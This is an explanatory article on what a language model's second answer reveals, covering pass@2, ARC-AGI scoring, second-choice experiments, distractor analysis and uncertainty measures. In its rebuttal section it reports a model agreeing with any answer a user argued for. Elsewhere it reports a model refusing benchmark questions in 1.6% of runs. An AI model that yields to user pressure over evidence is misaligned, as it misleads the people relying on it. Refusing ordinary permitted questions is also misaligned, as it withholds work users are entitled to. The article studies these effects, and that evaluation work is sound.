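Testers rarely know $p$, so they estimate pass@2 from a batch of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs are correct, the estimate is the share of all possible pairs that contain at least one correct run. For example, six runs form 15 possible pairs. If two of the runs are correct, six of those pairs are entirely wrong, so the estimate is 9/15, or 0.60. Substituting 2/6 for $p$ in the formula would give 0.56. This method gives estimates that are too low on average because it allows the same run to be drawn twice.

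Hariri and colleagues argue against ranking models by pass@*k* because the rankings take many runs to stabilize. They ran eleven models 80 times each on four sets of competition mathematics problems and counted the runs needed before the order of the models stopped changing. On problems from HMMT, a 2025 contest, pass@*k* rankings needed about 70 runs on average, while rankings based on average accuracy needed about 44. On problems from another contest, BrUMO, they needed about 49 and 27 runs, respectively.

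However, their reference ranking ordered models by average accuracy over all 80 runs, so the comparison favours average accuracy. A model that solves more problems occasionally but fewer reliably could rightly rank higher by pass@2 than by average accuracy, and under this comparison that difference would count as a failure to settle. Their results are good evidence that pass@2 is a noisy estimate of single-try accuracy, but weaker evidence against using it to measure success within two tries.

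### The two attempts in ARC-AGI

The best-known current tests that allow two answers come from ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit as two attempts per test grid.

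The rule still applied in 2026. *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, requires exactly two output grids for every test grid. An entry scores 1 if either output matches the answer exactly and 0 otherwise.

ARC Prize (2025) explained that some ARC-AGI-2 tasks are ambiguous and need two guesses to settle which reading is right. A second guess also protects entrants from accidental ambiguity and mistakes in the tasks. ImageNet's organisers allowed five labels for a similar reason.

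ARC Prize calls its measure pass@2, but the competition rules do not require the two outputs to be independent samples. An entrant can generate many candidates, rank them and submit the best two that differ, which makes the score closer to top-two accuracy. An entrant who runs a model twice and submits both outputs gets a pass@2 score in the strict sense, but gains nothing from the second attempt when the outputs match.

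Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a method far from plain repeated sampling. Several agents write and test programs separately, and then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. Because of this revision, the two outputs the system submits are not independent of each other.

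The winning score under the two-attempt rule rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). These totals do not show how much the second attempt contributed. A system could score 91.25% by getting 82.5% of the grids right on the first attempt and half of the rest on the second, or by getting all 91.25% right on the first attempt.

Random guessing adds almost nothing to the score, since even a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours per cell can be filled in a billion ways. The second attempt could still raise the score a lot, because a system may have narrowed a task to two plausible rules.

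People in ARC Prize's study also had two attempts, and every evaluation task was solved by at least two of them. The launch results therefore list the human panel at 100%, but the average person scored 60%. Between two and ten people tried each task, and the panel score counts a task as solved if any two of them succeeded. The 60% figure is better for comparing one system with one person.

ARC-AGI-3 uses a different method because its tasks are small interactive games. ARC Prize scores a system on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets 25% for it.

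### Either try right and every try right

Pass@2 counts a success if either sample is correct. Someone who relies on a model to do the same job every day may care more about whether both are. That measure is pass^2, and for a question with success probability $p$ it equals $p^2$. The two are linked:

$$\text{pass@2} + \text{pass\textasciicircum 2} = 1 - (1-p)^2 + p^2 = 2p$$

Accepting one success in two tries raises a model's score above its single-try accuracy by as much as requiring both tries to succeed lowers it. The average of the two scores is therefore always single-try accuracy.

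The gap between pass@2 (at least one of two tries is correct) and pass^2 (both are correct) depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions. Suppose one model always solves 80% of the questions and never solves the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving any question on each try. Both have a single-try accuracy of 80%. The first also scores 80% on pass@2 and pass^2, but the second scores 96% and 64%. With four tries, the second model's scores are 99.8% and 41%.

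Kelly and colleagues built their exam to measure this difference. They wrote short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept those that at least three of four people solved and at least one AI model got wrong. Each original question has three variants with the same logic but different details, making 136 families of four, or 544 questions in total. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

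From the six runs they calculated pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs is correct, and pass^4, the chance that all four are. Pass^4 is much stricter. If five of the six runs are correct, pass@4 is 100% because any four runs must include a correct one, but pass^4 is 33% because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong run. The strictest score requires all 16 runs across a family to be correct.

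| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost the same, so it tends to fail the same questions every time, and a second or fourth sample would rarely help. GPT-6 Luna's scores spread over more than 24 points, so many of its errors appear in some runs but not others. GPT-6.2 Sol leads Astra by half a point on pass@4, where one success in four is enough, but that gap is well within the error bars. Sol is behind Astra on the other three measures.

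Small differences between models on a single try become much larger when every run has to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole families. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on families to questions that a model failed in all six runs, and about half to questions that it sometimes got right.

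At least one model had already failed each question, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. The strict score is also sensitive to rare events that have little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

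## Does a correct second choice show that the model knows something?

When a model answers a question wrongly, it may have been guessing, or it may have had some evidence for the right answer but slightly more for another option. Its second choice can help distinguish these cases. On a four-option question, a model that was guessing should get its second choice right one time in three, while a model with some evidence should do better.

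Psychologists devised this test for people long before language models existed. They wanted to know whether a person who fails to detect a faint signal has sensed nothing or has only a weak impression of it.

### Two theories of a wrong answer

Under an all-or-none theory, a person detects the signal with probability $d$ and then always answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses among the $n$ options, so the share of correct first choices is

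$$A_1 = d + \frac{1-d}{n}$$

Every wrong answer comes from a guess, so second-choice accuracy is $1/(n-1)$ however large $d$ is.

Signal detection theory instead assumes that every option produces an impression whose strength varies at random. The correct option's impression is stronger on average, and the person chooses the option with the strongest impression. On a miss, a distractor happened to produce the strongest impression, but the correct option still tends to produce a stronger one than the remaining distractors. Suppose the strengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct option's average is higher by 1. With four options, the first choice is right 55% of the time, and the second choice is right on 55% of the misses. For an all-or-none observer with the same first-choice accuracy, the second choice would be right on only 33% of the misses.

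In 1961, Swets, Tanner and Birdsall showed observers a faint light at one of four possible times and asked for their first and second choices of when it had appeared. Solomon (2007), in *Contrast discrimination*, reports that the observers' second choices were correct more often than chance, as signal detection theory predicts. But the simplest version of the theory did not fit the results, and Swets and colleagues had to assume that stronger signals also vary more.

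Later results were mixed. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, five people chose which of three intervals contained a touch. Their first choices were right 77.7% of the time. When the first choice was wrong, the second was right 67.35% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Yellott and Curnow (1967), in *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, showed four students a grid of 16 letters for a few thousandths of a second. Exactly one letter was an S, a T or a U, and the student had to say which. After a wrong answer, the student chose again from the remaining two. These second choices were right 51% to 54% of the time, where chance was 50%, and no student's results differed significantly from chance. Across all four students, about 53% of roughly 2,400 second choices were right, so the students may have retained a little information,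 but far less than the observers in the touch experiment did.

Yellott and Curnow also discuss an earlier experiment in which people did beat chance when guessing briefly displayed words. The experimenters thought people might have recognised a few letters clearly and used them to narrow down the possible words. People could then make good second guesses about the whole word even if their detection of each letter was all-or-none.

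A correct second choice can also follow a slip, in which an observer sees the target but presses the wrong button. Solomon estimated that, of the four observers he analysed, one corrected 58% of these slips with the second response, another corrected 70%, and the other two corrected none. A language model can make a similar error if it is biased towards a particular letter or position. Its second choice may then be correct because the model had the knowledge to answer correctly the first time.

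Second choices that fail to beat chance are ambiguous too. Solomon took part in his own experiment, and his second choices for the faintest targets looked like guesses. He suggests he may simply have chosen them more or less at random. Two other observers had results close to those of Swets and colleagues. A modified threshold theory, in which random noise sometimes crosses the threshold, also fitted the 1961 data, though slightly less well than the alternatives. Second choices that beat chance therefore rule out the strict all-or-none theory, but not every theory with a threshold.

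Memory researchers have used the same test to ask whether memories only weaken or sometimes fail completely. Parks and Yonelinas (2009), in *Evidence for a memory threshold in second-choice recognition memory responses*, concluded that memories fail below a threshold. The answer may therefore differ between tasks, including those a language model performs.

### Partial knowledge and elimination

Educational testers wanted to give credit to students who could rule out some options but not pick the right one. In 1956, Coombs, Milholland and Womer proposed that students cross out every option they believe to be wrong. On a four-option question, a student gains one point for each wrong option crossed out and loses three for crossing out the correct answer. A student who correctly narrows the question to two options gets two of the three possible points, while crossing out options at random earns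 nothing on average.

In answer-until-correct scoring, students keep choosing until they find the right answer, and earn less credit with each attempt. The score shows where the correct answer ranks in a student's order of preference, although the student may rethink that order after each wrong answer.

A model can beat chance on its second choices by elimination alone. The table shows the effect on a four-option question when the model rules out some distractors and guesses among the remaining options.

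| Distractors ruled out | First choice correct | Second choice correct after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

A second-choice accuracy of 50% could mean that the model ruled out one distractor on every question it missed, or that it ruled out two on a quarter of them and none on the rest. Neither case requires a graded preference among the remaining options.

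Whether elimination counts as knowledge depends on how the model does it. In the earlier planet question, a model that knows some astronomy might rule out Mercury and Earth because giant planets spin quickly, and then guess between Jupiter and Saturn. Another model might discard an option because it is a joke or is worded differently from the rest, which would show only that the model has learned how people write tests.

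A tester can look for the second kind of elimination by asking the model to rank the options without seeing the question. If the correct answer ranks second just as often on the questions the model originally missed, its second-place ranking is little evidence that the model knows the subject of the test. Replacing weak distractors with ones that other models often choose would also make elimination harder.

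### The right answer among the top five tokens

Open questions partly avoid this problem, because they give the model no distractors to rule out. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses them to argue that models hold much more knowledge than their answers reveal. In one of its examples, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia.

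Tao and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on questions about films, books and general facts. The general questions came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The researchers instructed the models to reply "unsure" if they did not know the answer, then calculated Hits@*k* over each model's most probable tokens.

The main result concerns Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. On DBpedia, the correct answer matched the model's top token on 17.2% of questions and one of its top five on 57.9%. If these figures measured knowledge, the model would have known the answers to more than three times as many questions as it answered correctly.

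However, the paper's appendix gives lower figures. It groups the questions by how often the people, places or things they ask about occur. For the same model and the top five tokens, it reports 48.3% for the most common group, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for the least common. These figures are inconsistent with 57.9%, because no average of them can be that high. The effect remains, though, since even the lowest figure is about twice 17.2%.

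The matching rule is a more serious problem. A token counts as correct if it shares at least three consecutive characters with the answer, so "the" would match "Netherlands" and "Johannes" would match "Johnson". As described, the rule does not exclude common words, and the paper does not report how often tokens would match by chance. One way to estimate that rate would be to compare each question's top tokens with the answer to an unrelated question.

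Accidental matches become more likely as the list gets longer, and many of the paper's comparisons use the top 100 tokens. With a list of that length, Llama 3 8B scores 90.5% for the most common DBpedia group and 87.1% for the least common. Its accuracy when it writes out an answer nearly halves, from 9.8% to 5.1%. Tao and colleagues infer that the model has stored facts about obscure subjects but fails to express them. However, accidental matches would also produce a score that barely changes with how well known the subject is.

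Other results raise the same doubt. On the most common group of book questions, Llama 3 8B scores 67.8% with 100 tokens, while the larger Llama 3 70B scores 44.2%. The larger model is unlikely to have stored so much less about books. Tao and colleagues also find that newer models score higher, and suggest this is due to newer training data. But Llama 3 also has a larger vocabulary than Llama 2, with about 128,000 tokens compared with 32,000. A larger vocabulary contains more long tokens, which have more chances to share three characters with an answer.

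Tao and colleagues ran a stricter test, which required the model to complete its alternative answer:

1. When the model's reply is "unsure", take its list of most probable tokens.
2. Remove tokens that begin with "uns", are empty, have fewer than three characters or consist only of common function words.
3. Add the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue from there.

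This recovered far fewer answers than expected from the top-five scores. On the most common DBpedia group, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. The largest gain in the paper was for Llama 3 70B, from 11.2% to 23.0%, and Mistral 7B gained only 0.2 points. If "unsure" counts as a miss, second-choice accuracy was about 4% for Llama 3 8B and 13% for Llama 3 70B.

These figures may underestimate what the models know, because the procedure tries only one alternative and the correct answer may be third or fourth. They may also include some lucky guesses, since a model can often get a question about nationality right by naming a large country. Still, they are better evidence than three matching characters. Some "unsure" replies did hide a correct answer, but on this evidence the second choice was not correct in most cases.

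The prompt probably made the model more likely to reply "unsure", because one of its two examples gives that reply to a question about the capital of an invented country. Blocking the reply also has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure. Whenever the alternative is wrong, the model gives a false answer instead of "unsure".

### What the choice of wrong answer reveals

A wrong first choice can be informative even without the second choice. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied which distractors 189 models chose on 31,554 multiple-choice questions from 14 benchmarks. The models ranged from very small ones released in 2019 to large ones from 2026. For each question, the researchers recorded each model's probabilities for the option letters, with reasoning turned off.

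They analysed the results with the nominal response model, a statistical method that R. Darrell Bock introduced in 1972 for tests taken by people. It gives each test-taker a single number for ability, $\theta$, and gives each option $k$ two numbers of its own. The intercept $c_k$ sets how attractive the option is at average ability, and the slope $a_k$ sets how its attraction changes as ability rises. The probability of choosing option $k$ is then

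$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\theta + c_j}}$$

This is the softmax function again. The next table applies it to the planet question, with invented slopes of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 for Jupiter, Saturn, Mercury and Earth, and intercepts of 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

| Ability | Jupiter (correct) | Saturn | Mercury | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.7% | 7.6% | 34.2% | 56.4% |
| 0 | 23.5% | 38.7% | 23.5% | 14.3% |
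| 2 | 60.0% | 36.4% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

Saturn accounts for about 8% of the wrong answers among test-takers of the lowest ability and 91% among those of the highest. Ordinary scoring gives both Saturn and Earth zero, but a test-taker who chooses Saturn is probably more able than one who chooses Earth.

Fei and colleagues found that recording which option a model chose gave, on average, 101% more Fisher information per question than recording only whether it was right. Fisher information measures how precisely ability can be estimated from a response, so in principle a test scored this way needs about half as many questions for the same precision. The calculation assumes that the nominal response model describes the answers correctly. If it does, recording the chosen option can never give less information, so a gain on every benchmark is less impressive than it sounds.

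In a second, more direct test, Fei and colleagues fitted the option numbers on some of the models, then estimated the ability of the others from their wrong answers alone. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.943 with the ranking based on all the responses, where 1 would mean identical order. Using only whether each answer was right gave 0.979. Wrong answers alone were nearly as useful for ranking the models as the usual score. The wide range of models made this easier, since almost any sensible measure will distinguish a tiny 2019 model from a leading 2026 one.

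But knowing which distractor a model chose does not automatically improve a ranking. Fei and colleagues compared their estimates for 48 models with Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. Plain accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.866 with the leaderboard. Bock's original method had a lower correlation, 0.766 when it used all the probabilities and 0.831 when it used only the chosen option. Fei and colleagues' version reached 0.920 after they adjusted for each model's typical confidence, its bias toward certain letter positions, and its behavior on questions that are too hard for it. Without those adjustments, the method apparently counted some of these tendencies as ability.

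These results show that errors are far from random and that stronger models tend to make different errors from weaker ones. The pattern across thousands of questions can reveal a model's general ability, but it doesn't establish what the model knows about any one question. A model that chooses Saturn may know that giant planets spin quickly, or it may have learned an association between Saturn and the wording of the question.

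### A second attempt is a different test

A second attempt comes after the first answer, and sometimes after feedback, so it may not match the answer that ranked second beforehand. In the planet question, the model gave Saturn a probability of 0.45 and Jupiter 0.35. If the feedback "not Saturn" only removed that option, Jupiter's probability would rise to 0.64 and the model would choose it next. In practice, the feedback can change the whole ranking, or the model can repeat Saturn.

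Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, tested how models respond when a user disputes an answer. They asked eight OpenAI models two physics questions and ran three of the models at four levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 17 settings. One question asked how fast a basketball is moving after it descends a ramp one metre high. The best of the three options treats the basketball as a rolling hollow ball, while the others treat it as a solid ball or ignore the rolling. The second question showed a ball whirling on a string and asked which of five paths it would take if the string broke.

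Dunlap and colleagues first had each setting answer each question 40 times. They then gave it an invented conversation in which it had chosen one option and explained why, and the user had argued for another. They used every pair of options in both orders, ten times each.

| Model and reasoning effort | Ramp, asked directly | Ramp, after the dispute | String, asked directly | String, after the dispute |
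|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 35.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 0% | 66.7% | 0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 2.5% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5, high | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

On the ramp question, GPT-5 mini could recognise a good explanation that it had not produced itself. When asked directly, it chose the option that ignores rolling all 40 times, so counting its answers would not have revealed a runner-up. The best answer appeared in four of the six invented disputes, and the model picked it all four times, whichever side had argued for it. It never produced that answer when it was missing from the conversation, so its score was four out of six, or 66.7%.

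GPT-4.1 nano improved for a different reason. On the string question, it accepted the user's suggestion every time. The user suggested each of the five options equally often, so the model's accuracy rose from 2.5% to exactly 20% without any physics. On the same question, GPT-5 at minimal effort usually stuck to the answer that the researchers had invented for it, and its accuracy fell.

Two questions are too few to rank the models, and the invented first answers were often ones that a model would not have given. The experiment is more useful as a warning about method, because a model can do better on a second attempt either by recognising the right answer or by agreeing with the user. Telling these apart requires testing both cases where the user is wrong to dispute the first answer and cases where the user is right.

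A reasoning model may also make a second attempt without being asked, by working through a problem again before it replies. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution in such reasoning with the later ones. It tested five open-weight models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

They report that later solutions corrected a wrong first one in only 2.0% to 7.1% of cases, although the lowest figure in their table is 0.9%. These percentages exclude cases where both the first and later solutions were right, but include cases where a correct first solution was followed by a wrong one. If those are also excluded, later solutions corrected a wrong first one in about 5% to 8% of cases on AIME and 1% to 4% on GPQA Diamond.

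The GPQA rate is far below the 33% that a random choice among the other three options would achieve. But a later solution can reach the same answer as the first, and presumably most did, so the low rate doesn't show that the models' second-ranked answers were worse than random. The top two options in a ranking always differ, so second-choice accuracy scores an alternative that another attempt may never produce.

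Jiang and colleagues also found that later solutions were less stable. They took correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, cut them off partway through, and had the model finish each one 100 times. The new endings were wrong 0.7% of the time for first solutions and about 18% for later ones. Some of this difference may be due to problem difficulty, because the model may work out three or four solutions more often on harder problems.

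### What counts as knowing?

So far, a model has shown some knowledge by ranking an answer highly, completing it from one token or recognising it in an argument. *Inside-Out*, a 2025 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, tries to define knowledge more precisely. It pairs each correct answer with each incorrect one and measures knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If Jupiter, the correct answer, ranks second out of four, it outscores two of the three incorrect answers, so the model gets two thirds for that question. Random ranking would average one half.

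This measure gives substantial credit for a second-ranked answer. Implausible wrong answers would inflate the score, but Gekhman and colleagues took theirs from the model's own samples, so they were at least answers the model might have given.

Researchers scored answers both by the probability the model gave them and with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. Across three open-weight models, the knowledge score from the probe was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the score from the probabilities. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. A second sample or a list of the most frequent answers would not reveal this knowledge.

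Researchers train a probe on answers already marked right or wrong, so its success can be interpreted in more than one way. The probe can only find information that is present in the model's activity, but the model may be unable to use that information when it writes. This might count as knowledge to someone who cares about what a model could be made to do, but not to someone who has to rely on its answers.

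*WikiProfile*, a 2026 benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, separates storing a fact from recalling it. A model that has stored a fact may recall it directly, only after reasoning, or not at all. A correct second choice could belong to any of these groups. The model may answer correctly when the question is worded differently, it may need to reason first, or it may have ranked the answer second by chance. Asking about the same fact in several ways helps distinguish these cases, because an answer ranked second by chance is unlikely to be ranked there each time.

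## What does the gap between the first and second answers say about uncertainty?

A model's second answer may be almost as probable as its first or much less probable. The margin is the first answer's probability minus the second's. In the planet question, Saturn had 0.45 and Jupiter 0.35, so the margin was 0.10.

Two other common measures of uncertainty use the same probabilities. The highest probability is that of the first-ranked answer alone. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the options:

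$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one option has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ options are equally probable. For four options, the maximum is about 1.39 nats.

The three measures can disagree, as two invented distributions show.

| | A: 0.40, 0.38, 0.12, 0.10 | B: 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
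|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | 1.22 nats | 1.33 nats |
| First two answers together | 0.78 | 0.60 |

A and B have the same highest probability. A is more uncertain by margin because its first two answers are nearly tied, but B is more uncertain by entropy because its probability is spread more evenly. With only two options, highest probability, margin and entropy always agree on which distribution is more uncertain. With three options and the same highest probability, margin and entropy always disagree, because raising the second probability shrinks the margin but also lowers the third probability, making the distribution less even.

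The best measure depends on the decision, and all three are more useful if the probabilities match observed frequencies. Someone deciding whether to accept the first answer or pass the question to a person needs the highest probability, because one minus that number is the chance of an error, which is 60% for both A and B. The margin helps to decide whether to compare the first two answers more closely, as in A, where a little evidence could reverse their order. Entropy suits someone who has to investigate every plausible option. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely options, which is 3.4 for A and 3.8 for B.

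For a system that shows its user two answers, the total probability of those two matters most. This total is twice the highest probability minus the margin, so for a given highest probability, a smaller margin is better. A's two answers include the correct one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for B's.

### How well the signals find errors

In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2, a large open-weight model, on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The model answered each question once, at temperature zero, and Sun calculated entropy and highest probability from the probabilities of the option letters.

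| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.844 nats | 1.567 nats |
| Average highest probability | 0.554 | 0.249 |

Sun then flagged questions with high entropy or a low top probability and asked them again. The second prompt included the model's first reply, a note that its entropy was high, and an instruction to start afresh. Accuracy on the flagged questions rose from 42.6% to 80.8%, with 2,912 answers changing from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 60.7% to 84.0%. Asking every question again gave 84.4%, so Sun had already flagged most of the questions that a second attempt could fix.

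The same signals were much less effective on the two Qwen models that Sun tested. The table gives first-attempt accuracy. For every model except DeepSeek-v3.2, the last column can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Model | Questions flagged | Accuracy if flagged | Accuracy if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 61% | 42.6% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner | 21% | 31.7% | 87.7% |
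| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58% | 73.4% | 80.4% |

There are also reasons to doubt the DeepSeek-v3.2 probabilities. Entropy cannot be lower than the negative logarithm of the highest probability, and the two are equal only when all options with nonzero probability are equally likely. Among the correct answers, the averages of these two measures match to six decimal places. Sun also tried 16 combinations of thresholds, and the share of flagged questions took only three values. Both results would be expected if the recorded probabilities always gave one letter a probability of 1 or split it equally between two or more letters.

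First-attempt accuracy was also only 14% in history and 16% in law, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. Much older models score 40% to 70% in these subjects when they reason first. An error in how the program read the letter probabilities could explain both the ties and the low scores. If so, some of the improvement came from reading the second replies correctly. The study also cannot show how useful the margin is, because the margin is zero in every tie.

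A tester who cannot see probabilities can sample several answers and measure how much they vary. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 130 prompts and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, sampling five answers to each prompt and taking the most common one as the model's answer. That answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five samples agreed and 61.6% when they did not.

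The published figures imply that when just one of the five sampled answers differed from the rest, the majority answer was right slightly less than half the time, even though a margin of 0.6 between the top two answers seems large. But in 40 of the 101 errors, all five answers were identical, so no measure of variation among them could detect the error.

Arana and colleagues prefer entropy to the margin because the margin ignores how the remaining votes are divided. A three-to-two split has a margin of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.67 nats, while a split of three, one and one has a margin of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.95 nats. The three-to-two split is therefore more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy. They did not test which measure better predicts errors.

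The results also varied by task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right and wrong answers, entropy scored 0.656 on multiple-choice questions, 0.680 on mathematics problems and 0.963 on instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The last score is hard to interpret because the program recorded only whether each reply obeyed the instruction, so entropy measured variation in right-or-wrong marks rather than in the content of the replies.

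### Adding "I don't know" to the options

A third approach is to change the question slightly and see whether the answer changes. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked four small open-weight models each question twice, first with four options and then with "I don't know" added at a random position. If a model switched to any other option the second time, they treated the model as unsure and discarded its answer.

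The experiment used 100 questions from each of four tests, which gave 1,600 pairs of answers in all. The models changed half of their wrong answers (322 of 644) but only 16% of their right ones (149 of 956). Only 32 of the 471 changes were to "I don't know". In the rest, the model switched to another of the original options.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compared methods by adding the share of questions answered wrongly to the share on which a method discarded a correct answer, so a lower total is better.

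| Method | Wrong answers plus discarded correct ones |
|---|---|
| Keep every answer | 40.25% |
| Discard answers with unusually high entropy | 36.56% |
| Ask the model whether its answer is correct | 32.56% |
| Second Guess | 29.44% |

The third figure is probably too low. In the detailed results for that method, the combined score always equals the error rate, as if the method had never discarded a correct answer. Yet on one test, Llama 3.1 8B kept only about 58 of its 80 correct answers. Second Guess's lead over this method is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

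The reason the models switched is less clear. Inserting an option also changes the letters and positions of some other options, and Hanna and Feng found that moving options around was enough to change many answers. The study had no control that added a different fifth option or only reordered the original four. It also did not report whether the models switched to their earlier runner-up, as one would expect if a small margin caused the change. The benefit shrank as accuracy rose and disappeared for the best model on the easiest test, so the method may not help current leading systems much on ordinary questions.

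### Ignorance or several right answers

Even a perfect measure of spread would not reveal its cause. A runner-up may have a high probability because the model does not know the answer, or because the question has more than one correct answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. Only one hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes, so a model that divides its probability between insulin and something else lacks knowledge. Several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, so a well-informed model could reasonably divide its probability among them.

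Researchers call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain even with full knowledge aleatoric. Tomov and colleagues separate them by comparing the model's distribution $p$ with a true distribution $p^*$ over the right answers:

$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = -\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i + \sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. The last term is the epistemic part. It measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only when the two match.

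Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.67 to one answer and 0.33 to another. The margin is 0.34 and the entropy is 0.63 nats, but how much of that uncertainty is epistemic depends on which answers are right.

| Right answers | Epistemic part |
|---|---|
| Both, in the proportions 0.67 and 0.33 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.40 nats |
| Only the second | 1.11 nats |

Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any set of probabilities a model produces, there is one possible truth under which its epistemic uncertainty is zero and another under which it is at least $\ln n$. No formula that uses only those probabilities, such as the margin, the highest probability or entropy, can tell the two cases apart. The problem is smaller if every question has exactly one right answer, because widely spread probabilities then leave little for the correct option.

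### Repeating an answer in the prompt

We can learn more by suggesting an answer to the model and seeing how the probabilities change. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues added sentences such as "Another answer to question Q is Paris" to the prompt, up to 100 times, and asked the question again. They reasoned that a model with good knowledge of a question should not change its answer much just because the prompt mentions another. The table rescales each pair of probabilities to sum to one.

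| Question | Starting probabilities | Effect of repeating the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of the UK? | London almost 1, Paris almost 0 | London falls only to about 0.96 |
| What is the national instrument of Ireland? | The harp 0.936, uilleann pipes 0.063 | The harp falls to nearly 0 |
| Name a city in the UK | London 0.958, Manchester 0.041 | London stays relatively high |

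The last two questions start with similar margins. Under repetition, the model stops giving the only right answer to the Irish question, but it still gives London a substantial probability on the city question, where both answers are right. The method can therefore distinguish two cases that look almost the same in the original probabilities.

To turn this into a score, the researchers ask for an answer, add it to the prompt and ask for another. If the second answer does not depend on the first, the probability of any pair is the product of the two separate probabilities. Mutual information measures the departure from this rule:

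$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose two answers each have probability 0.5. If mentioning one has no effect on the next reply, each of the four possible pairs has probability 0.25 and the mutual information is 0. If the model always copies the answer it has just seen, only two pairs occur, each with probability 0.5, and the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The entropy of a single answer is 0.69 nats in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

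Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues prove that mutual information is a lower bound on their measure of epistemic uncertainty. A high value indicates a lack of knowledge, but a low value does not rule one out, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. To prove this bound, they assume that correct answers to the same question are independent. That is debatable, because a person who has just read that one answer is London might name a different city to be helpful.

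They tested the score by using it to decide which questions Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, should decline. On trivia questions that mostly had one right answer, it did about as well as entropy. They then mixed trivia with an equal number of requests to name an example of some category, choosing requests on which the model's answers varied widely but were nearly always right. The entropy method declined almost all the questions with high entropy, while the new method answered many of them and made few mistakes. They designed the mixture to expose entropy's weakness, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary questions.

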